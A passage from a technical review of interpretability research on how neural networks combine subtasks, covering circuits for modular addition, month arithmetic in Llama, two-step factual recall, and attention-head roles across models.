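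But circuits for the wrong rules account for two-thirds to three-quarters of the advantage over random components. Sheng and Fu attribute this to features that all the tasks share, such as the format, in which every answer begins with `exact` and ends with the name of one or more hypotheses. Only the remaining 15 to 20 percentage points are specific to the right subtasks. When the researchers extracted circuits by a different method, which looks for the smallest circuit within a fixed loss, the difference between right and wrong circuits was 4 points in dense models and 13 in sparse ones.

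These results are hard to reconcile with the ablation of bridge nodes. Running only the union of the subtask circuits removes the bridge nodes and everything else outside those circuits, so it should do at least as much damage as removing just the bridge nodes. But the union retained 92% of predictions in sparse models, and removing the bridge nodes from the sparse reinforcement-learning model lowered its average compound accuracy to 61%. That model is only one of three seeds, and the share of predictions retained may be a more lenient measure than getting every token right.

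### What the bridge nodes might do

Bridge nodes could select the rules a goal requires, put them in order, or route each hypothesis to the right place in the answer. In AND-OR, for example, a model that can apply both rules still has to identify "or" as the outer connective. Prompting experiments suggest that this coordination is a separate difficulty from applying the rules. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that success depends on recognising that a task is a composition and matching each skill to the right step.

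The extra components may simply write brackets. None of the example subtask answers contains a bracket, but every compound answer needs a pair, and a missing bracket makes the whole answer wrong. Measuring accuracy separately for each token would show whether the ablated model gets the brackets, the choice of inner rule, or the hypothesis names wrong.

Applying the same rule twice may also require extra components, such as the second copy of an operator discussed earlier. In the sparse reinforcement-learning model, removing bridge nodes lowered performance by 59 and 68 points on the nested tasks, compared with 7 and 6 on AND-OR and OR-AND. But the nested tasks also had more bridge nodes, and AND-OR-AND lost 53 points even though its proof needs only one side of the "or".

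Finally, the bridge nodes could belong to a memorised solution for each kind of goal. Sheng and Fu took models trained on the original data and tested them on deeper combinations of rules. After the curriculum and reinforcement learning, accuracy was 95.79% on familiar kinds of problem and 0.42% on deeper ones. A model that routes between general rules should do better on the deeper problems. But the same models scored below 3% when only the format or the distractors changed, so their failure on deeper proofs isn't specific to composition.

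### Training on subtasks alone

If compound tasks need something that subtasks don't, training on subtasks should leave it undeveloped. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, but didn't examine circuits. One version of the model was trained on single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. Another was trained on sequences of operations and had to give the final state. Both had 30 steps of reinforcement learning with 128 prompts each, and a reward only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths up to 30.

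The tasks have three levels of difficulty. The first level repeats insertion in five kinds of data structure, and the second mixes insertion and deletion. In the third, the model builds a tree by splitting a list into parts, processing them separately and merging the results.

Training on single operations helped only slightly with repeated insertion and little or not at all with mixed sequences. On the branching task, accuracy quickly fell to near zero as problems grew longer, although the model performed the individual steps almost perfectly. Training on compound tasks improved compound performance at all three levels and maintained or improved performance on single operations. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry on mixed sequences in two other models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and in a pilot study where models called software functions.

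They explain the asymmetry by the way errors accumulate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error on single operations, and $T$ the number of operations in a compound task. Under some assumptions, they prove that

$$\Pr[\text{failure on the compound task}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T \ge T .$$

The factor $C_T$ depends on how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise during a compound task. With perfect coverage it equals $T$, so an error rate of 1% allows a failure rate of up to 20% over 20 operations. It is larger if compound tasks often lead to situations that are rare in training, such as deleting from a structure that earlier insertions have produced. In the branching task, the model must also choose which of several steps to do next, a choice that never arises with a single operation. The bound then doesn't apply, and even perfect accuracy on single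 operations doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the branching task.

Good performance on a compound task guarantees good performance on single operations that resemble its first step, if a mistake in that step always ruins the final answer. Errors don't accumulate in this direction, because a model that rarely fails the compound task must then also rarely fail the first step.

The bound only limits how bad transfer can be, so it doesn't prove that transfer must be poor. The experiment also gave the compound version more practice, because training steps were equal but each compound prompt contained several operations. The explanation doesn't require missing components either, since a model could have every component it needs and still fail a long task through occasional mistakes. The models also write out their reasoning, so they can read an intermediate result back as text, and one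 circuit doesn't have to pass it to another internally.

The Lean models complicate the second half of the asymmetry, because those trained only on compound proofs solved about 3% to 4% of the subtasks. The results may differ because He and colleagues started from a pretrained model that could already perform many single operations, whereas Sheng and Fu trained theirs from scratch.

### Learning to combine known subtasks

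Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to combine subtasks it already knows. In the Lean experiment, the model that started with training only on subtasks still failed almost every compound problem after reinforcement learning on compound tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar failure on chains of three to five algebra problems, where reinforcement learning helped only if the supervised data had included some two-part chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but models that had learned both skills rarely solved problems that required combining them.

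Other experiments succeeded in training models to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, then learned through reinforcement learning to combine them in ways they had not seen. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used questions about invented people. One subtask was to recall facts from training, the other was to use facts given in the prompt, and the compound task required both. A model trained on the two subtasks answered 35% of compound questions correctly when the questions used familiar sequences of relations. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 compound questions nearly doubled its performance.

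This model had two advantages over the subtask-only Lean models. It already solved a third of the compound questions, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. Its subtask questions also required chains of two to five facts, so it had already been trained to link steps and only had to learn to link facts from different sources. After reinforcement learning, its remaining errors came later in the chain and mostly involved recalling facts rather than reading them from the prompt. Cheng and colleagues studied only the model's behaviour. They suggest that future work could locate the attention heads for the two subtasks and trace how reinforcement learning recombines them.

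## Is the same arithmetic circuit used when addition is one step of a larger task?

Behavioural experiments like the one by Cheng and colleagues can't show whether a model that combines two skills uses the same components as it does for each skill alone. Addition is a good test case because researchers know in some detail how small networks add, and can easily make addition one step of a longer problem, for example by replacing a number with a variable or asking for a month.

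### Adding numbers and variables

Exoo and colleagues trained the small transformer described earlier to add modulo 59, which means that sums wrap round to 0 after 58. Each prompt assigns values to some of 12 variables and then asks for the sum of two operands, which can be numbers or variables. One of their examples, with underscores for padding, is

`a 3 c 58 _ d 19 f 6 b 47 _ + b f =`

The answer is 53 because b is 47 and f is 6. The plus sign comes before the operands to mark where the addition starts.

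The network has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has an MLP. Each head applies a fixed matrix ($OV_1$ in the first layer, $OV_2$ in the second) to the information it moves.

In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it. The vector at the position of 47 then contains the number 47 and a tag, $OV_1(b)$, and the vector at 6 contains the number 6 and the tag $OV_1(f)$. The equals sign attends to the two operands and gets the same two tags. In the second layer, it attends most to the numbers with matching tags, 47 and 6, and copies $OV_2(47) + OV_2(6)$ to its own position, where the MLP turns this vector into 53. When an operand is already a number, the equals sign attends to it directly in the second layer.

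The lookup is a variant of an induction head, a common mechanism that lets transformers continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, an induction head finds the "B" that followed the first "A" and copies it to the output. Here the network finds the number that followed "b" but passes it to the MLP instead of the output.

### How the MLP adds

The MLP uses a method that earlier research had found in other networks trained on modular addition. It treats each number $n$ as an angle on a circle, $2\pi k n / 59$, where $k$ is a whole number that sets the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping. For operands $n$ and $m$, each neuron receives an input of the form

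$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59} n + \alpha\right) + \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59} m + \beta\right),$$

with its own phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This is a sum of two waves, not yet the wave of a sum. But if the neuron squares its input, the result contains the product of the two cosines, and

$$2\cos x \cos y = \cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y).$$

The first term on the right depends only on $n+m$. The output weights combine many such neurons, so their waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. In the idealised version in Exoo and colleagues' theory, the operands 47 and 6 give 53 a score of 2, the doubles of the operands (35 and 12 modulo 59) a score of 1, and all other numbers a score of 0. The trained neuron they plot matches the cosine formula almost perfectly.

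### Evidence for a single adder

An MLP always gives the same output for the same input vector, so the network reuses its adder if the MLP receives the same vector whether or not the operands are variables. When prompts contain the same addition in different forms, such as $3+4$ and $b+4$ with $b=3$, the vectors just before the MLP point in nearly the same direction. Prompts with different additions give clearly different vectors. Each vector is also nearly parallel to $OV_2(n) + OV_2(m)$, whatever else the prompt contains.

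The researchers then ran the adder by itself. For every pair of numbers, they computed

$$W_U\big(\mathrm{MLP}(OV_2(n) + OV_2(m))\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for each possible answer. This path involves no variables and skips the first layer, and it was right 99.94% of the time, which is all but two of the 3,481 pairs. This is more direct evidence of functional reuse than an overlap between two masks.

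The architecture makes the result less surprising. The network has only one MLP, so both kinds of addition have to use it. The MLP's inputs are nearly identical in the two cases, which rules out separate neurons for numbers and variables. The same attention head also delivers both kinds of operand through the same matrix, so the operands probably share a format. In the experiment by Csordás and colleagues, the networks that learned addition twice had no attention to bring their operands to one place. A larger transformer has many heads and MLPs, so it has room for a second adder.

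The variable lookup is also an easy first step to build on because it retrieves a number that is already a token in the prompt, which automatically meets the format requirement for chains. In a sum of three numbers, the first result would come out of the MLP, and this network has no later MLP to process it. Exoo and colleagues also did not train the network to look up a variable without adding, so the experiment tests the reuse of only one of the two subtasks.

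### Held-out combinations

The training data left out about 30% of the pairs of numbers. If it left out the pair 1 and 3, for example, the network never saw $1+3$, or $c+3$ with $c=1$. Some variables also never appeared in one of the two operand positions. The trained network got 99.4% of the left-out pairs right, and 99.6% of the prompts with variables in new positions.

The withheld pairs mainly test whether the network has learned a general rule for addition, since it never saw them in any form. The withheld positions are a better test of composition, because the network has to pass a familiar variable to the adder by an unfamiliar route. Exoo and colleagues could have tested composition more directly by withholding a pair only when one of its numbers was the value of a variable.

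The network generalised to all additions of plain numbers only when its training data included at least a quarter of the possible pairs. To handle two variables, it needed about one two-variable prompt for every five prompts with only numbers. Like the Lean models, it needed some training on the compound task as well as the subtask.

### The adder comes first

The network learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps, while the lookup was only beginning to form. Accuracy on prompts with variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the network began to read variable operands and match their tags at the equals sign.

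For another 9,000 steps, the network failed completely on prompts with two variables when $b$ was the second operand, although it could already add and could look up other variables. The first layer attended too weakly to $b$, so the second layer didn't find its value. This improved between steps 14,500 and 16,000. The delay suggests that the network did not learn a single lookup rule for all variables at once. The paper links the failure to withholding $b$ from one operand position, but it is inconsistent about which position.

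Exoo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the lookup would come to feed the existing adder. They consider a simplified network in which the adder and the first layer already work, and the second layer attends mainly to numbers in the operand positions. They prove that one step of gradient descent on prompts with one variable mainly adds the term

$$\sum_v OV_1(v)\,\big(OV_1(v) + p\big)^{\top}$$

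to the matrix that controls attention in the second layer, where $p$ encodes the position of the equals sign. This term makes each tag attract attention from a matching tag. It arises because the adder raises the score of the right answer when it receives the missing operand, so attending to that operand reduces the error. An adder that already works therefore steers training towards supplying it with inputs. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including a single assignment per prompt and orthogonal encodings for all tokens and positions.

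The mechanistic analysis covers one training run. In a second run, accuracy jumped in a similar way but at different times, and a different variable lagged behind. The researchers report the same attention patterns across runs.

### Inserting an adder

Exoo and colleagues relied on training to produce a shared adder. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) instead gave some of their networks an adder before training. The revised version of the paper covers 46 small transformers that add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits.

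These networks process digits and carries rather than doing modular arithmetic on whole numbers. They write the answer from left to right, so they must compute carries before writing the first digit. The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues found sorts each pair of digits into one of three cases. A sum of 10 or more produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less does not, and a sum of 9 produces one only if it receives a carry from the digits to its right. Later steps resolve the uncertain cases. Subtraction has the same structure with borrows, except that the network must also determine whether the answer is negative.

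In 14 cases, the researchers copied the weights of an accurate addition network into the first two layers of a new, usually larger network, then trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. To find out which parts the trained network used, they ablated individual nodes (an attention head or MLP at one token position) and recorded which kinds of question the network then got wrong. One such network used 96 nodes, and 48 nodes came from the inserted adder. The last column assumes that all 48 are among the 96.

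| Question | Inserted nodes used | Other nodes used |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 of 48 (88%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 of 48 (83%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 of 48 (60%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |

At least 34 of the inserted nodes must be used for both addition and subtraction with a positive answer. But subtraction also relies heavily on the other nodes, and when the answer is negative, it uses the inserted nodes only slightly more than the others.

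Subtraction can use the same nodes as addition without reusing the addition computation. During training, the weights of a node that originally added two digits typically changed so that it also computed both differences, $D - D'$ for positive answers and $D' - D$ for negative ones. In one mixed network, the two kinds of subtraction encoded borrows along almost the same direction (a cosine of about 0.9), but addition encoded carries along a nearly unrelated one (about 0.21). Addition is also a separate task from these subtractions, not a step in them.

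Two variants come closer to testing whether an unchanged adder is useful. Every 100 training steps, Quirke and colleagues reset either the inserted attention heads or both the heads and the MLPs to their original weights. They conclude that this constrains learning too much. The network with both reset got 3,120 subtractions per million wrong, compared with at most 5 for the six-digit networks that could adapt freely. Its accuracy was still 99.7%, but they don't report whether it subtracts with the help of the adder or mostly with its new layers.

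### Where the mixed networks fall short

Inserting an adder did not reliably make the networks more accurate. With the adder, an 11-digit network got about 1.1% of additions wrong, and an 8-digit network got 0.12% of subtractions wrong. The 8-digit and 11-digit networks trained from random weights got at most 13 questions per million wrong in either operation. At 9 digits, the network with the adder did better. Each comparison involves only one or two training runs, so luck may explain much of the difference.

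The researchers also mean-ablated every node except those they had identified as useful. In the 6-digit and 8-digit mixed networks they studied most closely, this preserved 89% and 92% of addition accuracy, respectively, and between 19% and 66% of subtraction accuracy, depending on the network and the sign of the answer.

The search had overlooked backup nodes. Several attention heads in the last layer deliver the borrow, and removing any one of them has almost no effect. In the 6-digit network, restoring about ten such nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94%, while adding random nodes had little effect until there were about 80. Counting shared nodes by removing one at a time will also miss backups, so the figures in the table may be too low.

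### Engineered and spontaneous reuse

When a network starts with an adder, gradient descent begins from weights that already handle pairs of digits and carries. Adapting these weights may be much easier than learning new ones, even if a network trained from random weights would have learned addition and subtraction separately. The 83% and 60% in the table therefore show that training can adapt an adder to subtraction, but they are weak evidence of how often the two tasks would share a circuit if the network didn't start with an adder.

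Networks trained from scratch are more informative about whether sharing arises without inserting an adder. Quirke and colleagues report that nodes in these networks also serve both operations, so the insertion can't be the only cause of sharing, but they give no matching percentages for them. The experiment by Exoo and colleagues is cleaner because nobody placed an adder in the network or specified that it should use the same one for variables.

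### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large language models have no comparable limit on how many adders they can learn, and they don't necessarily add the way small specialised networks do. Quirke and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combines lookup tables with estimates of magnitude. When it adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95.

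The second pathway depends on a feature, a pattern of activation with an identifiable meaning, that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Researchers extract features by training a second network to imitate the model's MLPs. This feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where the model has to predict when a measurement will end. The measurement starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted about 39 minutes, so it should end at minute 45.

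The same feature helps the model predict the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to add. The model must first use what it has learned about the journal to work out which numbers to add, and it is still unclear how it does this.

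When a prompt asks for (4 + 5) * 3, the sum is an intermediate value rather than the answer. The features for 4 + 5 still push the model towards answering 9, as they would in a simple addition. But other features respond to the upcoming multiplication and help the model use the 9 to reach the correct answer, 27. This suggests how a model can reuse an operation without outputting its result too early. But this is only one example, and it comes from an approximate reconstruction of the model's computation.

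### Sums in equations, code and stories

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested reuse on many more prompts in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They gave three open Llama models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by how much patching them changed the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are more widely shared across formats than the less important ones.

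For addition and subtraction, the researchers selected about 100 to 500 top-ranked neurons per layer in each of the three formats, then kept only those common to all three. This nearly restored full performance, while keeping random neurons did much worse. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the kept neurons only had to perform the last part of the computation.

For calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, they also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. However, both runs had the same operands, and in the largest model a simple probe can read the answer from layer 19 onwards, so the copied activations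 may just have contained the right answer. The result shows that the later layers can use these activations in either format, but not why the model failed.

The neurons' roles were also only partly consistent. In the largest model, 54% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same functional categories, such as responding to sums in a certain range, in all three formats. The researchers leave multi-step problems to future work.

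### What month is six months after August?

Questions about months provide the best evidence so far that a large model uses an ordinary adder inside a longer computation. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, a model can add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. It could also work directly on a circle of 12 months without computing 14. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the ordinary sum first, then converts it, for months, weekdays and hours.

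They first used training to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the month and the number of months. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either quantity separately and get the expected answer in over 95% of cases. After this MLP, the two quantities were no longer cleanly separable, and the result began to appear. Plain addition followed a similar pattern in the same layer.

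They then copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time across the three calendar and clock tasks. They also copied activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. In over 60% of these cases, the model gave the predicted sum, here 14, or a number 100 higher, and it never answered with a month.

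The test described earlier for reuse in a chain also helps explain some errors. When the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. They selected neurons separately for each task, according to how strongly each neuron writes to the directions that carry the task's result. All 16 neurons selected for months and all 15 for weekdays were among the 28 for addition, as were 25 of the 26 for hours. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing the rest of that MLP instead reduced it only to 86%.

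These neurons represent numbers as angles, as the small network of Exoo and colleagues does. Each group of neurons works with one period, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100, and together the groups identify the sum. These periods suit decimal numbers, but the model also uses them to add months, although a calendar has a period of 12. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) cites this as an example of reuse and reports another, in which a larger Llama model uses the same attention heads to track the remaining length of sentences, character strings and tables.

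Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward additions, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. They also did not test questions that require two additions, such as which month is six months after the month three months after August. All 28 neurons are in layer 18, so such questions raise the same problem as an operator nested inside itself.

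## Do pretrained language models carry out the steps of a two-step question?

When Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, it computes 14 before it arrives at February. With other questions, a model might skip the intermediate value. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, it could recall John Boyne and then his birth year, or it could use a learned direct link between the title and 1971. If it uses the direct link, it never computes the intermediate value $f(x)$, so its compound circuit can't be a chain of the two subtask circuits.

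Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both kinds of solution in 18 tasks, including these:

| First step | Second step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word to antonym | English to Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Movie to director | Director to birth year | *Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Landmark to country | Country to capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| Add 100 | Double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |

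Each prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a new input. Most prompts don't name the two operations, because the researchers didn't want to push the model towards taking the steps one at a time.

### The compositionality gap

Models often fail to combine two steps that they can perform separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick measure this with the compositionality gap, a term from earlier work on GPT-3 by Press and colleagues. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those for which it gets each step right on its own. Across four tasks, it shrinks from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter model. However, an instruction-tuned version of the largest model does no better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

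Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. But these models can use the steps they have written, so a smaller gap doesn't mean their circuits pass values to each other more reliably within one forward pass.

Some of the gap may come from the prompts. A model has to infer from ten examples that the task is to add 100 and double the result, and it may fail at this even if it can do the arithmetic. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap narrowed faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to eliminating it.

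The gap suggests that a network can have a working circuit for each subtask without a working connection between them. The gap doesn't show how the model solves the questions it gets right.

### Two mechanisms

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied those questions with a method called the logit lens. A transformer normally converts only the last layer's vectors into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers. If "authentic" has a high score in a middle layer while the model is turning "bogus" into "auténtico", the model has probably found the antonym before translating it.

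The researchers record the reciprocal rank of each value, which is 1 if its token has the highest score, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. For the intermediate value, they take the highest reciprocal rank across all layers and query tokens. If a value has several tokens, as a director's name usually does, they look only for the first.

In Llama 3 3B, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish word. On the movie task, they found no trace of the director before the model produced the birth year. Results could also differ between tasks with almost the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling compared with adding 100 and doubling. Across all tasks, 82% of the examples had a reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or of at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore distinguish a compositional mechanism, which computes $f(x)$ on the way to the answer, from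 a direct one, which shows no detectable sign of $f(x)$.

Both mechanisms can produce correct answers, and how often an intermediate value is visible in a task is only weakly related to the model's accuracy on that task ($r^2 = 0.22$). The intermediate value is also often visible when the model gets the combination wrong, which suggests that the first step worked and the failure came later.

### When the model takes the direct route

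Khandelwal and Pavlick found that they could partly predict the mechanism from the vectors a model uses to represent inputs and outputs. Let $e_x$ be the average input vector of the tokens in $x$, and $u_y$ the output vector for the first token of the answer $y$. For each task, they looked for a single vector $t$ such that

$$e_x + t \approx u_y .$$

They fitted $t$ on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. If one shift takes every movie title close to the right year, the model may be able to learn the whole mapping without representing the director.

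The trace of the intermediate value was weaker in tasks that the shift fitted better ($r^2 = 0.65$). Four other models gave similar results, with $r^2$ between 0.61 and 0.75. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training turns some functions into primitives, which the model computes directly, and that the model uses the compositional mechanism for functions it represents less well. On this account, going from a book to its author's birth year could be a primitive for the model, although people would describe it as two steps. The author's name would then play no part in the circuit.

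The correlation is based on only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six. Three of the 12 are antonym tasks that differ only in the target language. A shift may also fit well just because a task's answers resemble each other, as birth years do. How well a shift fits the second step alone predicts the mechanism nearly as well ($r^2 = 0.51$), so the fit for the whole task may not be what matters.

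### Values the lens can't see

The model may still compute the director but store it in a form that the logit lens can't detect. The lens tests only whether a vector resembles the one the model would use to output a particular word. A later component could read the director from another direction in the same vector.

Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their methods can decode only some of what a model represents, but they argue that the directions used for output are fundamental to the model. They also repeated the analysis with a patchscope, which copies a vector into a second prompt that makes the model repeat words, and checks which word the model repeats. The patchscope gave similar results for the two mechanisms, although the correlation with the fit of the shift fell to 0.30.

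They also tested whether the model uses the intermediate values they found. They took a vector from one prompt and inserted it into another with the same first step but a different second step. For example, the vector could come from a prompt for the German translation of the antonym of "philosophical", which is "practical", and go into a prompt for the Spanish translation of the antonym of "bogus". If the vector represents "practical" and the model uses it to answer the Spanish prompt, the answer should move from "auténtico" towards the Spanish for "practical".

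On antonym tasks, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, while the score for the predicted Spanish answer rose by only 0.20. That rise is evidence that the model can translate an antonym from another prompt. But the score for the German answer rose by 0.24, so the vector must also have carried something about the German translation. The evidence for arithmetic is weaker, because the vector mainly made the model give the final answer to the vector's source prompt.

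The effects were smaller for examples with no visible intermediate value, as one would expect if the model doesn't use one. But the researchers inserted the vector at a single layer and position, which they chose using examples where the value was visible. The effects could also be smaller because the model keeps the value somewhere else.

Even a more refined lens can miss a word that the model uses. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which accounts for how later layers usually transform a vector. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model, single-step antonym and translation prompts and replaced the vector at the input word with the vector for another word. The model then answered for the new word in 80% of antonym and 88% of translation cases, so these vectors clearly carry the word. Yet in layer 4, the lens ranked the word only about 200th, even at the word's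 own position.

The lens did much better with country names, ranking them first or second from the first layer on. Zahedi and colleagues think it works poorly on words with many meanings. If the logit lens has a similar weakness, the absence of a director's name is more informative than the absence of an ordinary word would be, but it still doesn't establish that the model never computes who the director is.

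### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Interventions give stronger evidence when the intermediate value is easy to find. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It traced how features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

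They then changed these features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that make the model name a capital left the Texas features largely unchanged, but the model no longer answered with a capital.

In the most direct test, they used a second prompt, about Oakland, to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some part of the model must therefore find the capital of whichever state these features represent. Places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger activation, so this part may not handle all places in the same way.

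Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that leads directly to the answer, alongside the two steps. Both can contribute to the same answer, so finding the intermediate value doesn't show that the answer depends entirely on it. A circuit for this task that included the shortcut could contain both a chain of subtask components and components that neither subtask needs.

The researchers present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of typical behaviour. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But others have found similar steps in open models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions about state capitals and found groups of neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. *ADAG* (2026) describes the Claude and Llama results as very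 similar, but notes that both relied on people interpreting the graphs by hand.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the second step on many more questions about the capital of the state or country containing a city. At the token for the city, they replaced the direction for one state or country with the direction for another. This could change Gemma's answer to the matching capital in 92% to 98% of cases. They used only questions that Gemma already answered correctly, so the result doesn't show how often it chains facts successfully.

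These prompts also name the relations, as in "the capital of the state containing", but most of Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts don't. Naming them may encourage a model to take two steps. The studies are consistent if a model chains some facts and links others directly.

None of these experiments establishes that the model reuses a subtask circuit, because the researchers did not identify the circuit for a simple prompt such as "The capital of Texas is", disable it, and check whether the swap to "Sacramento" still works.

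### Where the second step happens

To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model first has to identify the performer, John Lennon. It may therefore have to look up his spouse in later layers and with different components than it would if the prompt gave his name.

*Hopping Too Late*, by Biran and colleagues, studied this in 2024 with 82,020 two-step questions and six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They excluded questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing. For instance, a model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine" might be relying on an association between the song and Ono.

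Biran and colleagues used a patchscope to describe what a vector represents. When models answered correctly, they could read the intermediate value at the end of the first step's description, here the word "Imagine", in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer at the last token of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate value first appeared in layer 9 on average and the answer in layer 13 or 14. They concluded that early layers find Lennon, middle layers carry information about him to the last token, and later layers find Ono.

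If this is right, a model can fail because its later layers lack the fact about Lennon's spouse. To test this, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, so that the model could process it with the earlier layers. They call this back-patching. It corrected the model's answers to 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrong despite knowing both facts.

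These figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer network has nearly 500 pairs. Their other evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate value appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Still, back-patching shows that a model can sometimes fail at a compound task even though its weights could solve it if the right vector reached them.

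Later studies suggest that the steps don't always happen in order. Liu and colleagues found no reversals in two-step questions, but reversals became more common as the number of steps increased. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at the last token in layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate value became readable at the subject of the question, in layer 5.6. An answer that appears this early can't be the result of a completed chain. They suggest that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The early answer might then act as a rough guess that influences the final choice, especially in weaker models.

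Zahedi and colleagues found that Gemma used the state at the city's token but not at the last token of the prompt, even though the state was also readable there, just before the capital appeared. This is another reason not to rely on reading alone, because the readable state at the last token looks like the second step in the sequence that Biran and colleagues described. The second step may therefore begin at the city, or while attention moves information from the city to the end of the prompt. The two studies used different models, so the location may also vary between them.

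### Familiar heads in unfamiliar roles

It is also risky to infer how a model solves a compound task from the types of attention head it contains. A model may have the same types of head as GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) without combining them in the same way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this inference in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. All three use about 1 billion parameters per token, but OLMoE has 7 billion in total.

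Besides IOI, the tasks were greater-than (continuing a range of years with a later year), successor (continuing sequences such as the days of the week), and variable binding (recalling which of two people lives in which city). Xu calls these composed tasks because they use several kinds of attention head. The study didn't extract circuits for separate subtasks, so it tests whether models assemble familiar kinds of component in the same way. That is a less specific question than whether they chain two subtask circuits.

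Xu selected heads by their attention patterns. Previous-token heads attend to the token immediately before the current one. Name movers attend from the end of an IOI prompt to the correct name, and S-Inhibition heads attend to the repeated name. Each of the other tasks had its own pattern, such as attention from the end of the prompt to the starting year. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu replaced the selected heads' outputs with their averages.

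| Task | Heads removed | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| IOI | Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
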